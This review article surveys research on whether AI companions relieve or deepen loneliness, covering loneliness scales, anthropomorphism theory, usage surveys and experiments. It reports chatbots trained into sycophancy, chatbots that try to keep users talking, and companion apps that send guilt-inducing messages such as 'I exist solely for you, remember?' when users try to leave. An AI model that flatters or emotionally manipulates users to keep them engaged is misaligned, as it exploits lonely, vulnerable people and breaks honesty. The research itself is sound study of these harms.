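# Loneliness, anthropomorphism and reliance on agreeable AI companions

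## Loneliness, anthropomorphism and agreeable AI

AI companions are chatbots that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. In surveys of young people, those who use them report more loneliness than those who don't. One influential theory in psychology holds that people who lack human connection are more likely to see a humanlike mind in a machine. Chatbots also tend to be warm and to agree with their users, largely because of how companies train them. Some researchers worry that lonely people turn to companions, feel that the bond is real because the chatbot seems to have a mind, and stay because it agrees with them, until they depend on it. Others think that companions ease loneliness, or that the worry about dependence goes beyond what the evidence supports.

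### Loneliness and the UCLA scale

The World Health Organization's news release *Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* (2025) describes loneliness as the painful feeling that comes from a gap between the social connections a person wants and the ones they have. Social isolation is an objective lack of contact. The two often occur together, but a person can have one without the other. A retired man who sees one friend a week is isolated but not lonely if he wants no more contact than that. *Experiences of Loneliness Across the Lifespan*, a review of interview studies, quotes a person with "a huge amount of friends" who felt immensely lonely among them.

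WHO estimates that loneliness affects one in six people worldwide. The rate is 17 to 21% among people aged 13 to 29, and highest among teenagers. It is about 24% in low-income countries, compared with 11% in high-income ones. Young people also use AI companions the most, so surveys would show some overlap between loneliness and companion use even if neither caused the other.

Passing loneliness can be useful because it pushes people to seek company again, while chronic loneliness is more stable. *Evaluating the Efficacy of a Guided and Unguided Internet-Based Self-help Intervention* traces this distinction to earlier clinical work. Experimenters can induce an hour of loneliness in a laboratory but cannot ethically impose years of it, so most evidence on chronic loneliness comes from questionnaires. *Alone together online* also distinguishes emotional loneliness, which comes from lacking an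 intimate attachment, from social loneliness, which comes from lacking a satisfying circle of peers. A chatbot could more plausibly stand in for a confidant than for a circle of friends.

The most common questionnaire is the UCLA Loneliness Scale. Respondents rate 20 items from never (1) to always (4). In the current version, one item asks how often they feel short of companionship, and another asks how often they feel close to others. Researchers reverse the scores for nine items, including the one about closeness, because higher answers to them indicate less loneliness. Totals run from 20 to 80, with higher totals indicating more loneliness. *Hikikomori in the Middle East*, a study of social withdrawal that used the scale, reports internal consistency between 0.89 and 0.94 across four groups, which means that people who score high on one item tend to score high on the rest.

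Large surveys rarely have room for 20 questions, so many use a three-question version that asks how often the respondent lacks companionship, feels left out, and feels isolated from others. Each answer scores 1 to 3, for a total of 3 to 9. *Psychometric evaluation of the Perceived Stress Scale (PSS-10) in Ecuadorian adults*, which used the short form, reports that it correlates at 0.82 with the full scale, so the two share about two thirds of their variance. The short form has no agreed cut-off. *Clinical relevance of loneliness in the treatment of depression* notes that most studies classify people as lonely if they score above 4 or above 6. Someone who scores 5 may therefore count as lonely in one study but not in another, and the percentage of "lonely users" a study reports depends partly on its cut-off.

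Both versions measure how often a person has certain feelings, but not whether the person wants company now. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, measured that separately with the statement "I want or need someone to talk to right now" and two matching statements about support and company. They added this scale because people who have been lonely for a long time may come to distrust others and lose the urge to approach them, so someone can have a high UCLA score but little desire to connect. A theory about the need for connection may therefore hold for one measure and fail for the other.

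### Anthropomorphism and the three-factor theory

Anthropomorphism means attributing humanlike traits, such as feelings, intentions or consciousness, to something that is not human. Psychologists commonly measure how people attribute mind along two dimensions, experience (the capacity to feel, for instance, pain or joy) and agency (the capacity to plan and act). Some researchers treat consciousness as a third dimension, and studies of robots and chatbots often also measure general human likeness.

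Guingrich and Graziano combined all four into one score. Their participants rated 22 statements about Replika, a companion app, such as "The Replika chatbot has consciousness of itself", and the researchers averaged the ratings. A user who thinks that Replika plans cleverly but feels nothing can therefore get the same score as one who thinks that it suffers but can't plan, though the two would presumably treat it quite differently.

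People can treat a machine socially without believing it has a mind, so the behavior is weaker evidence of that belief than it looks. Research since the 1990s, under the name Computers Are Social Actors, has found that people tend to respond to computers as they would to other people. A person can thank a chatbot out of habit while believing that nobody is there. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a US survey from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, 43% of people who used AI for social or personal purposes agreed that it understands them as a person, and 36% that it cares about their well-being. But one respondent wrote that AI does not care about them and is merely good at making them feel as if it does. That person would probably score low on a questionnaire about whether AI has a mind, but might still be attached to it.

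The standard explanation for why some people anthropomorphise more than others is a three-factor theory that the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo published in 2007.

- **Knowledge about humans.** People know far more about human minds than about any other kind, so human knowledge comes to mind first when they reason about an animal or a machine. They correct for it if they have better information and bother to use it. The more humanlike the thing looks or sounds, the more readily that knowledge comes.
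- **The need to understand and predict.** Treating a thing as if it had wishes and plans is a handy way to guess what it will do next. People should do more of this when the thing behaves unpredictably, or when a good guess matters to them.
- **The need for connection.** People who lack human company can look for it elsewhere, and a thing with a mind is better company than a thing without one.

Suppose two people receive the same message from the same chatbot on a Sunday evening, saying it has been thinking about what they said yesterday. They know equally well how such systems work and find the app equally predictable, but one has spent the weekend with family, while the other has spoken to nobody since Friday and minds it. The theory predicts that the second person, who feels a greater need for connection, will agree more strongly that the chatbot has feelings. It doesn't predict that this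 person will use the app more or like it more, though both could be true for simpler reasons, such as having a free evening. Psychologists have tested the prediction on gadgets, robots and chatbots since 2008.

Chatbots are an unusual case for the theory, which Epley and his colleagues developed to explain why people see minds in gadgets, which give them little reason to. A chatbot writes fluent sentences in the first person, so nearly everyone draws on their knowledge of humans to understand it. Loneliness may therefore add less to people's tendency to see a mind in a chatbot than in a gadget.

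### AI companions and why they agree

Some companies build chatbots specifically for companionship. Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) names CHAI, Character.AI, Nomi and Replika as examples and describes them as virtual friends, confidants and even therapists. At the time, Character.AI marketed itself to children as young as 13, and services that claimed to admit only adults relied on users to state their own age.

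Most companionship with AI happens outside apps designed for it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of UK adults in which 5% used AI designed for companionship and 68% used general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT. In the Elon survey, 83% of companion users had used ChatGPT in the previous six months and 8% had used Character.AI. Those figures cover use for any purpose, so they can't show which app people confided in. Some users do make a general assistant more personal. In the Elon survey, 28% had told their chatbot how to treat them, 19% had named it and 16% had given it a gender. Defining "AI companion" by product would miss most of this, so a useful definition includes any chatbot that a person uses for friendship, romance or emotional support.

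Two behaviors of these systems matter for dependence. Sycophancy is a tendency to affirm the user's views and actions whether or not they deserve it. Relationship-seeking is behaving as if the model wants a bond, for example by showing emotion, sharing things about itself or expressing investment in the user. The two can occur separately, since an impersonal assistant can endorse every plan and a warm one can tell users they are wrong.

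Both habits can come out of ordinary training. Developers commonly show people two replies to the same message and ask which is better. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each reply a score $r$. In the standard formula, the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The developer then adjusts the chatbot so that it produces higher-scoring replies, with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour.

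Suppose a user describes a quarrel with her sister, and one reply takes her side while the other asks how the sister might tell the story. If 55 raters in 100 prefer the first reply, the formula scores it about 0.2 points higher. If the chatbot gave each reply half the time before training and the penalty has a weight of 0.1, a common setting, training multiplies the odds of the agreeable reply by $e^{0.2/0.1}$, or roughly 7.4. A fully trained chatbot then takes the user's side about 88% of the time, a much stronger lean than the raters had. The score doesn't show whether raters chose a reply because it was right or because it was pleasant. Real training mixes in other signals, and developers can penalise flattery directly, so the 88% illustrates the mechanism and is not an estimate of how any actual chatbot behaves.

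Another problem, as Kirk and colleagues point out, is that developers typically train models to win approval in brief, isolated exchanges, while people use them for months. A rater who enjoys a flattering reply doesn't have to live with the consequences of its advice. Someone judging a single conversation also can't tell whether people will tire of a behaviour or be slowly harmed by it. In the month-long trials that followed the UK survey, the appeal of relationship-seeking models did fade.

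AI models seem to be getting warmer. Kirk and colleagues gave 100 test prompts to each of 100 leading models released between 2023 and 2025, and had GPT-4.1 score the answers for relationship-seeking from 1 to 10. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year. The AI grader may be biased, and the analysis stops at 2025, so it leaves out the models people use now. In the Elon survey, 35% of companion users said their chatbot sometimes agrees with them too much, and 27% said it sometimes tries to keep them talking.

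### How many people use AI for companionship

In the newest large survey, the polling company Gallup worked with the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital to question more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. Gallup's researchers said they could not tell whether loneliness led young people to use AI this way, the use affected their social lives, or something else explained both.

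The UK survey by Kirk and colleagues also produced a figure of 33%, here the share of adults who had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. The 2,028 respondents matched the census, but they had signed up for a study of conversations with AI, which may have attracted people already at ease with it. Even so, 4% of UK adults would be over two million people, and worries about dependence apply much more to them than to the larger group who tried it once or twice.

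Estimates of how many people use AI for companionship can differ severalfold depending on how a survey defines it. The Elon figure is 27% of adult internet users in the United States. Rainie and Husser (2026), who directed that survey, screened 4,031 adults in May 2026 and counted as "companion users" those who used AI at least occasionally and had used it in the past six months for any of seven purposes. One purpose was amusement, and 66% of companion users had used AI to entertain themselves. Only 20% had turned to it when lonely, and 9% had used it for romantic chat. This means that about 5% of all adult internet users had turned to AI when lonely, and between 2 and 3% had used it for romantic chat.

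Verasight's *Almost no one has bonded emotionally with an AI chatbot* asked 1,000 US adults in November 2025 a narrower question, whether they had ever felt an emotional or romantic connection with a chatbot, and a similarly small share (6%) said yes. Figures for American teenagers vary even more. Spark and Stitch Institute's *New Data Reveals How and Why Teens Are Turning to AI Companions* cites Common Sense Media's finding that 72% of 13-to-17-year-olds had used an AI companion at least once. Hopelab's *Lessons From The Field* (2026) cites a national survey by the Rithm Project in which 18% of teenagers used AI for personal and relational support. Only the 72% figure includes teenagers who just tried a character chatbot once for fun.

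None of these percentages measures emotional dependence, which means needing the AI for comfort and feeling distress at losing it. The closest measure is the Elon survey's question to companion users about how they would feel if they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters. 24% said they would miss it a lot, 40% a bit and 36% not at all. People can miss something without depending on it, so the 24% is better read as an upper limit on emotional dependence than as an estimate of it.

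### The disputed chain

The argument that agreeable companions make lonely people dependent runs through several steps, and each could hold or fail separately. Two terms help in keeping them apart. A mediator is a step through which a cause works, and a moderator is a trait or condition that makes an effect larger or smaller. Guingrich and Graziano proposed anthropomorphism as a mediator: the desire to connect leads people to see a mind in the chatbot, and seeing a mind there makes the conversations matter more for their dealings with other people. Loneliness could also act as a moderator, if the same flattering reply affects a lonely person more than someone with plenty of company. Put together, the chain goes like this:

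1. Loneliness makes a person readier to see a humanlike mind in a chatbot.
2. Seeing a mind there makes the chatbot affect the person more.
3. Agreement from a chatbot has a stronger pull on lonely people than on others.
4. Regular use leaves the person lonelier than they would otherwise have been.
5. The lonelier person comes to need the chatbot for comfort and feels distress at the thought of losing it.

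## The view that AI companions relieve loneliness

People who defend AI companions expect regular use to make lonely people less lonely. Some of them sell the technology. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, has floated AI companions as a solution to American loneliness. Researchers make a more careful case, which starts from the shortage of other remedies. *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner* points out that a doctor can diagnose loneliness and counsel a patient about it but cannot prescribe social connection.

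Some people can't easily meet others. *Efficacy of relational agents for loneliness across age groups* (Sha, Loveys and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a bedridden person who may wait several days for a visit, while a chatbot answers at once. Other people have company but can't talk to them about a problem that carries stigma, and some evidence suggests that people prefer to tell certain secrets to a machine. Sha and colleagues add that it may not matter in practice whether the machine understands, since people seem to benefit as long as they feel understood. People interviewed for Data & Society's *All the Lonely People* often described relief at not having to worry about being judged or burdening the listener.

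Defenders also argue that a companion often doesn't replace human company, because the user had none. *Assessing the Topics and Motivating Factors Behind Human-Social Chatbot Interactions* asked 59 Replika users why they had started. Fourteen mentioned loneliness, including one who lived alone and another who was by himself in a hospital. For them, the fair comparison is with spending the evening alone, not with seeing a good friend. This argument is strong for a single evening but weaker over a year, because a user who had nobody to call in March might have found someone by June, and the app could make that more or less likely.

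### Reviews and surveys of existing users

The main evidence for this view is *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), a set of five studies in the *Journal of Consumer Research*. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review, the idea came from Replika's investors, who told Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School that reducing loneliness was one of the app's main features. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) first released most of the work as a working paper with the same title. The working paper gives the figures in detail.

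They began by training a language model to find mentions of loneliness in nearly 47,000 App Store reviews of ChatGPT and five companion apps. About 20% of Replika's reviews mentioned it, compared with 0.4% of ChatGPT's and between 1 and 6% for the other companion apps. Replika reviews that mentioned loneliness averaged 4.7 stars, while the rest averaged 4.0. The difference is 0.57 standard deviations (d = 0.57), where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 large. Reviewers who mentioned loneliness were also more likely to say that they felt heard (22%, compared with 6.5% of all Replika reviewers).

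Lonely people may be easier to please. One reviewer of Cleverbot, an older chatbot, wrote "It's only fun for lonely people but it's fun". People who felt worse may also have deleted the app without reviewing it.

An earlier survey that defenders often cite has the same problem. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika. They were lonelier than typical students but still felt they had a lot of social support. Thirty of them (3%) reported that Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts. PsyPost's *Can AI offer hope for loneliness and suicide mitigation among students* notes that this group found Replika more humanlike than other users did, and that some users complained of dependency. If the thirty are right about what helped them, they benefited greatly. But the survey had no comparison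 group and covered people who had chosen Replika, so it can't show how many students would have recovered without the app, or how many had tried it and felt worse.

### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

In April 2023, De Freitas and colleagues recruited 601 adults online and randomly assigned them to spend 15 minutes chatting with an AI companion, chatting with another participant, using YouTube, or doing nothing. Another group chatted with the AI after being told it was a person. Random assignment helped separate the chatbot's effect from the traits of people who seek one out. Everyone answered the three-question version of the UCLA loneliness scale before and after, scored here from 0 to 100.

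| Activity | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with an AI | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | 0.25 |
| Chatting with an AI they took for a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | 0.30 |
| Chatting with a stranger | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | 0.24 |
| Using YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | 0.11 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | 0.15 (an increase) |

The researchers concluded that the AI companion eased loneliness as much as a person did. Its users improved by 6.8 points and those who talked to a stranger by 7.1, but the groups were so small that the reported statistics imply a 95% margin of error of about 6.6 points on the difference. The experiment would have had trouble detecting whether the chatbot was half or twice as effective as the stranger. The stranger was also just another online worker typing for 15 minutes. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving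 Targets* (2026) raises the possibility that human peers offer something a chatbot doesn't, because knowing one person can lead to knowing others.

The 4.9-point rise among people who did nothing supports the argument about the empty evening. But those participants had to sit without any device, and few people spend a lonely evening like that. YouTube is a more realistic alternative. The chatbot's lead over YouTube was 3.7 points, with a margin of error of about 4.7, so on these numbers alone it could be due to chance. Later work by the same team makes the lead more credible. Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), a summary of a seminar by De Freitas, says a companion reduced loneliness more than YouTube or writing a journal did.

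The team excluded 305 of the 601 recruits for failing comprehension checks, mostly by misidentifying what the survey had asked them, but the results held when those recruits were included. Participants also expected less relief from the chatbot than they got (d = 0.47). If most people underestimate the relief, some who could benefit from a companion will never try one.

### Feeling heard

De Freitas and colleagues think companions relieve loneliness mainly because users feel heard, meaning that someone seems to understand their thoughts and feelings and receives them with attention, empathy and respect. In May 2024 they tested this with 1,381 adults and three chatbots, all built on GPT-4. One was a caring companion called Jessie, one was a general assistant told to stay formal and impersonal, and one could only help with grammar, arithmetic and converting units.

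After 15 minutes, loneliness had fallen by 8.7 points among people who talked to Jessie (d = 0.30) and by 2.1 among those who used the assistant (d = 0.07). It did not change among users of the third chatbot. On a 100-point scale of how heard they felt, users gave Jessie an average of 71, the assistant 25 and the third chatbot 12. In a mediation model, feeling heard accounted for about 6.1 points of the 6.6-point difference between Jessie's effect on loneliness and the assistant's. How competent the chatbot seemed accounted for much less.

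The random assignment shows that the instructions given to the chatbot matter. It gives weaker support to the claim about feeling heard, because participants rated both that and their loneliness after the chat. Someone whose mood had lifted for another reason might have rated Jessie as a better listener. Jessie also differed from the assistant in name, tone and willingness to talk about feelings. The experiment didn't separate the different ways a chatbot can make a person feel heard, such as asking a good question about a quarrel or taking the person's side in it. If much of the relief comes from agreement, developers may find it hard to reduce sycophancy without losing some of the relief.

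Asking people about loneliness before a chat might prompt them to report an improvement afterwards, so the researchers ran another experiment with 713 people and asked only at the end. Those who had talked to the companion scored 25.6 for loneliness, and those who had used the limited chatbot scored 36.9 (d = 0.40). According to the published version, neither self-disclosure nor distraction explains the effect on its own.

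All these experiments used a chatbot that the researchers designed to be caring, with no commercial reason to keep anyone talking. De Freitas and colleagues warn that apps built for other purposes may not relieve loneliness as well. Some of these researchers have since studied companion apps that send manipulative messages when users say goodbye, to stop them from leaving.

### Whether the relief lasts

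Relief measured just after a chat may not last the day. The team's week-long experiment, from April 2024, comes closest to addressing this. One group talked for 15 minutes a day to the companion, which now remembered earlier conversations, and rated their loneliness before and after each session. A control group only answered the loneliness questions once a day. The seven days were completed by 314 people in the chatbot group and 362 in the control group.

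Average loneliness fell from 36.6 before a session to 30.7 after it (d = 0.20). The drop was largest on the first day and then held steady, so people kept benefiting after the novelty had passed, at least within a week. After their sessions, chatbot users were about 5 points less lonely than the control group, but the difference was statistically significant on only four of the seven days.

There is little sign that the benefit built up. The gap between the groups did not widen during the week. Loneliness in the control group also fell, by 1.4 points a day, perhaps, as the researchers suggest, because a daily check-in felt caring. The control group's reported average was about 36, almost the same as chatbot users' average before each session, so users seem to have come back every day about as lonely as people who had no chatbot. This comparison of averages is not a formal test, but it is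 consistent with relief that wears off within a day.

In their 2024 abstract, the researchers wrote that the companion reduces loneliness over the course of a week, but in the 2026 abstract they described "momentary reductions in loneliness after use". In a popular article that To Vima republished, De Freitas wrote that companion users' loneliness fell by 16 percentage points over the week. The drop was 5.9 points, or 16% of the starting score, and it was the average change within a session, not over the week.

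Defenders can reply that feeling less alone for an hour each evening is worth something, even if the next morning is no different. That seems right as long as the hour doesn't replace something better, which this experiment couldn't test. It lasted seven days, the researchers set the length of the chats, and participants earned a bonus for finishing, so it doesn't show what happens when people choose how much to use a companion, or whether they see less of their friends. In a two-week trial with 296 students, described in UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, daily chats with an AI reduced loneliness no more than a one-sentence journal entry.

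Sasin also reports that lonelier people benefited more. Some of that pattern would appear without any chatbot, because people who score unusually high on loneliness at one moment tend to score closer to their normal level the next time. Showing that chatting helps lonelier people more would take a comparison with equally lonely people who didn't chat.

### What the meta-analyses add

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, cover longer periods than a week, but most of their evidence comes from elderly people and older technology. Sha and colleagues combined 14 studies with only 286 participants in total, whose average age was 75. Many of the studies tested robots, including a robotic seal and a robotic puppy. Loneliness fell by 0.55 standard deviations overall, but nine of the studies had no control group. The other five, which were randomised trials, found a reduction of 0.44,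 which was no longer statistically significant after an adjustment for the small number of trials. Correcting for unpublished results reduced the overall figure to 0.20, though Sha and colleagues think this correction is too large.

*Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* (Satake, Costello and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 17 studies whose participants had an average age of at least 60. Ten had usable data on loneliness, and together they showed a reduction of 0.35 standard deviations. That figure compares people with themselves before and after, because only three of the 17 studies were randomised controlled trials. People can report less loneliness over time merely because someone keeps asking, as the falling scores in De Freitas's control group show, so the agents may not have caused the reduction. Only one of the 17 studies used a large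 language model, the technology behind ChatGPT, and it lacked the data needed for the pooled estimate, which is therefore very weak evidence about current companions.

Reviews limited to randomised trials are less encouraging, mainly because they include so little data. Gou, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults*, found eight trials, of which three measured loneliness, in about 200 people. The pooled reduction was 0.67, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a reduction of 2.57 to an increase of 1.23, which is too wide to show whether the agents reduced or increased loneliness.

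*Efficacy of Technology-Based Interventions on the Reduction of Loneliness* (Meier, 2026) pooled seven randomised trials of technologies ranging from video calls to online therapy and found no reliable benefit. Only two of the trials tested a chatbot or a companion robot. A therapy chatbot reduced loneliness no more than a self-help book did among 81 young adults over two weeks. A robotic seal reduced loneliness by about one standard deviation among 34 older people in care over 12 weeks, but the seal doesn't hold conversations.

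One review focused on large language models, *General-Purpose LLM Chatbots as Informal Step-0 Support* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2025), pooled four experiments with 174 people and found a very large improvement in social connectedness (d = 1.29). This outcome combined several measures, including loneliness and perceived support, and the result depended heavily on individual studies. In surveys of 3,325 people, the review found no reliable link between using such chatbots and feeling connected.

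The reviews by Sha, Satake, Gou and Meier together include at most 13 randomised trials of AI companions that measured loneliness, and probably fewer, since the reviews overlap. For comparison, *Are loneliness interventions effective for reducing loneliness?* (2025) pooled 122 randomised trials of loneliness interventions in general and found an average reduction in loneliness of 0.50 standard deviations up to four weeks after the interventions ended.

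## The view that companions deepen the loneliness that draws people in

Some researchers accept that a companion can relieve loneliness for an evening but expect regular use to make people lonelier over months. Suppose a man moves to a city where he knows nobody and starts talking to a companion app at night. He comes to treat it as a person. It is always available, requires little of him and usually agrees with him, so dinner with a colleague who talks about himself starts to seem like hard work. He turns down two invitations and the colleague stops inviting him. By spring he is lonelier than when he arrived, which gives him more reason to use the app.

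Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, describe a potential "negative reinforcement loop" in which lonely people turn to companions and become lonelier with each round. Researchers have observed parts of it. People with few confidants are more likely to use a chatbot mainly for company, many users describe theirs as a friend, and the chatbots' warmth and agreement are easy to document. One experiment suggests that talking to AI about personal matters makes people less keen to discuss them with a human. The evidence that companion users then see less of other people is mostly correlational, and the full loop is an inference from these separate findings.

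### What Character.AI users reported

Critics of companions most readily cite a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,131 US adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month. On that app, people talk to characters that other users have created, from fictional heroes to romantic partners and therapists.

The researchers measured companionship in three ways. They asked people to pick their main reason for using the app, had GPT-4o classify people's descriptions of their relationship with the chatbot, and used language models to summarise and classify 4,664 chat sessions that 237 participants donated. Only 11.8% picked companionship as their main reason, but 51.0% described the chatbot with words such as "friend" or "partner", and 92.9% of the donors had at least one conversation that counted as companionship. Some of these conversations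 were play. One was a romance between a prince and a goblin girl who had swapped bodies, and the user who wrote it may not have been looking for a partner.

Well-being was the average of six ratings of life satisfaction, good and bad moods, loneliness, support and belonging. People who picked companionship as their main reason for using the app scored 0.48 points lower than others who used it equally intensively, a little over a third of a standard deviation by a rough calculation from the team's figures. People who described the chatbot as a companion scored 0.32 points lower, and among people who donated their chats, those whose chats contained more companionship also scored lower. Since all three measures agree, a quirk of one survey question probably doesn't explain the result. But half of the well-being score concerns social connection, so someone with few friends would tend to score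 low even without using the app.

The size of the gap also depends on what the researchers adjusted for. When they adjusted for the number of people a user could confide in, but not for intensity of use, the gap fell from 0.48 points to 0.22. Intensive use by itself was associated with higher well-being, perhaps because the intensity scale includes statements such as being proud to tell people about using chatbots, which contented people may be more likely to agree with.

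In human relationships, sharing personal things usually goes with better well-being. But among people who used Character.AI mainly for companionship, those more willing to share had lower well-being, by about 0.3 points for each standard deviation of willingness. Among other users, those more willing to share had slightly higher well-being. Heavier use also went with higher well-being among other users, but not among companionship users.

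These contrasts rest on the roughly 133 people who picked companionship as their main reason, and neither was statistically significant when the researchers used people's own descriptions instead. The chats also suggest a simpler explanation for the finding on disclosure. Of the most personal conversations, 60.8% dealt with emotional distress and 18.0% with suicidal thoughts, and one user asked whether the chatbot could be a "pretend parent". People in such distress would probably report low well-being no matter whom they confided in.

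The results on small social networks fit the critics' view less well. People with fewer confidants were more likely to use the app mainly for companionship, but one standard deviation fewer raised the probability by only about three percentage points. Companionship use was associated with lower well-being to about the same degree however many confidants people had, and a formal test ruled out all but a small difference. People with fewer confidants had clearly lower well-being whether or not they used the app mainly for companionship, so there was no sign that a companion made up for missing friends.

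The Stanford HAI news article *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that intense use went with poor well-being among people with small networks, but the estimates in the paper it covers imply the opposite. One standard deviation more intensity went with well-being about 0.36 points higher for someone with one standard deviation fewer confidants than average, compared with 0.14 for someone with one standard deviation more confidants than average. Zhang and colleagues read the same estimates as a sign that heavy chatbot use may weaken the benefit of having friends. The data fit both readings equally well, since both describe the same statistical interaction.

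### The "social snack"

Yutong Zhang, who led the study, compares AI companionship to a "social snack". According to Stanford HAI, a companion offers an appealing short-term fix for loneliness but lacks what people need for long-term emotional health. The researchers suspect that reciprocity is one of the things missing, because a chatbot has no life of its own to confide in return. It may also respond badly when a conversation turns serious. Elizabeth Dunn, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, makes a similar comparison in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. She would tell a starving person to eat the chips, but not to let them replace better food.

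A companion that gives no lasting relief from loneliness is harmless if its users still seek out other people. In a week-long experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, people who used a chatbot came back each day about as lonely as those without one, which fits the idea that companions give no lasting relief. For companions to deepen the loneliness that draws people in, they must also make people want human company less.

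*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 28-day study, run with OpenAI, that provides the most direct evidence on whether talking to AI changes whom people want to confide in. The study assigned 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for five minutes a day about personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. Before and after, participants said whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. In the group that talked about personal topics, preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Preference for humans fell by 5.4% in the group that chose its own topics, and preferences changed very little in the group given impersonal topics.

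The chatbot had no instructions to be supportive, so a purpose-built companion might shift preferences further. But participants only stated a preference. Someone who now says they would rather discuss a breakup with ChatGPT may still call their sister instead, or talk to both.

### Attachment and caregiving

De Freitas, whose experiments supply much of the evidence that companions bring relief, has also proposed an explanation for why people find them hard to leave. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* draws on attachment theory, first developed to explain the bond between infants and their caregivers. A person keeps an attachment figure close, feels distress at losing it, turns to it for comfort, and uses it as a secure base from which to go out and do things.

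De Freitas finds signs of all four in companion users. In one interview study, Replika users kept the app open while working, or talked to it before bed. In a survey, users felt closer to their Replika than to anyone except a family member. They expected to mourn losing it more than losing any other technology they were asked about, but less than losing a pet. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of 1,506 posts in a Reddit community for people with AI partners, quotes a user who had lost their companion: "I felt like a good friend had died". About 9.5% of the posts described dependency or addiction, while 71% mentioned no harm.

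De Freitas acknowledges that there is least evidence for companions acting as a secure base. That role matters most for the loop of loneliness and companion use, because a companion that gave people the confidence to go out would lead them towards others. De Freitas doesn't regard attachment to a companion as bad in itself, and considers it unsettled whether companions replace human contact.

The theory also describes a caregiving system, which motivates people to comfort someone who seems distressed. Companions can engage it by expressing needs of their own. An audit of five companion platforms found that all of them used emotional manipulation when users tried to leave, with messages such as "I exist solely for you, remember?" A user who logs off gives up a source of comfort and also seems to abandon someone in need. On this account, users may neglect their friends because they are caring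 for the chatbot instead, even if they still want human company. De Freitas suggests that older people who have lost the relatives or pets they looked after may be especially vulnerable.

This fits poorly with the idea that companions appeal because they are undemanding. Perhaps an app can be undemanding during a conversation but demanding when the user tries to leave. De Freitas offers two predictions that could test the account. First, making people more attached, for instance through repeated conversations, should make guilt-inducing messages more effective at keeping them in the app. Second, guilt about leaving should help explain any loss of human contact even among people who are equally attached to the AI. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) similarly lists users' protectiveness towards the AI as a potential harm, but presents its proposed causes and effects as speculative.

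### Drifting from practical to emotional use

Shi and colleagues argue that many people come to rely on AI for emotional support without meaning to. For example, someone might ask ChatGPT to help with a tense email, complain about the colleague who will receive it, and get a sympathetic answer. The next time they are upset, they remember how well that went. Shi and colleagues compare this to a friendship at work, which starts with a shared task and becomes personal. AI also has the advantage of being available at two in the morning, or right after a quarrel with the person one would normally call.

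They call the process path-dependent because each good experience with AI makes people more likely to choose it next time and makes it harder to go back to human support, which is less reliable. Only about 3% of interactions with ChatGPT and Claude involve emotional support, but in a US survey they cite, around a quarter of users had turned to AI for it. Lonely people are overrepresented among those users, but if drift is common, a person could enter the loop without being lonely at the start.

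A follow-up study gives some support to this view. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users for *Living with AI Companions* and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used chatbots more intensively at the start used them more for companionship a year later, even after the researchers accounted for how much companionship they had first sought. Those who had come for companionship also used chatbots more intensively later.

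But 108 of the 439 had stopped using the app altogether, and people who had come mainly for companionship were no more likely to continue than others. If an emotional bond made the app hard to leave, more of the people seeking companionship should have stayed. However, intensive users were more likely to stay, and some of them may have been strongly attached.

### Practice for some people, a substitute for others

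Another version of the argument is that companions widen the gap between people who have company and people who don't. Zhang Qiyang, Zhang Renwen and Liu Nan, of three universities in Singapore, made this case in "How AI companions could deepen social inequality" (*Nature Human Behaviour*, September 2026). According to SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026), they expect people with strong family ties and friendships to use companions as a supplement, for instance to rehearse a difficult conversation. Isolated people, and those with little access to mental health care, are more likely to use one as a substitute. They then get less practice with real people and may lose social skills, which the researchers call social deskilling.

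Their paper builds a framework from earlier studies and includes no new trial. SmarterArticles traces the idea to research on the early internet by Robert Kraut, who also co-authored the Character.AI study. In 2002, Kraut's team found that internet use predicted better outcomes for extraverts and people with more social support, and worse outcomes for introverts and people with less. They called this a "rich get richer" model. The effect could be stronger with AI companions, because a lonely person in a chat room was at least talking to other people.

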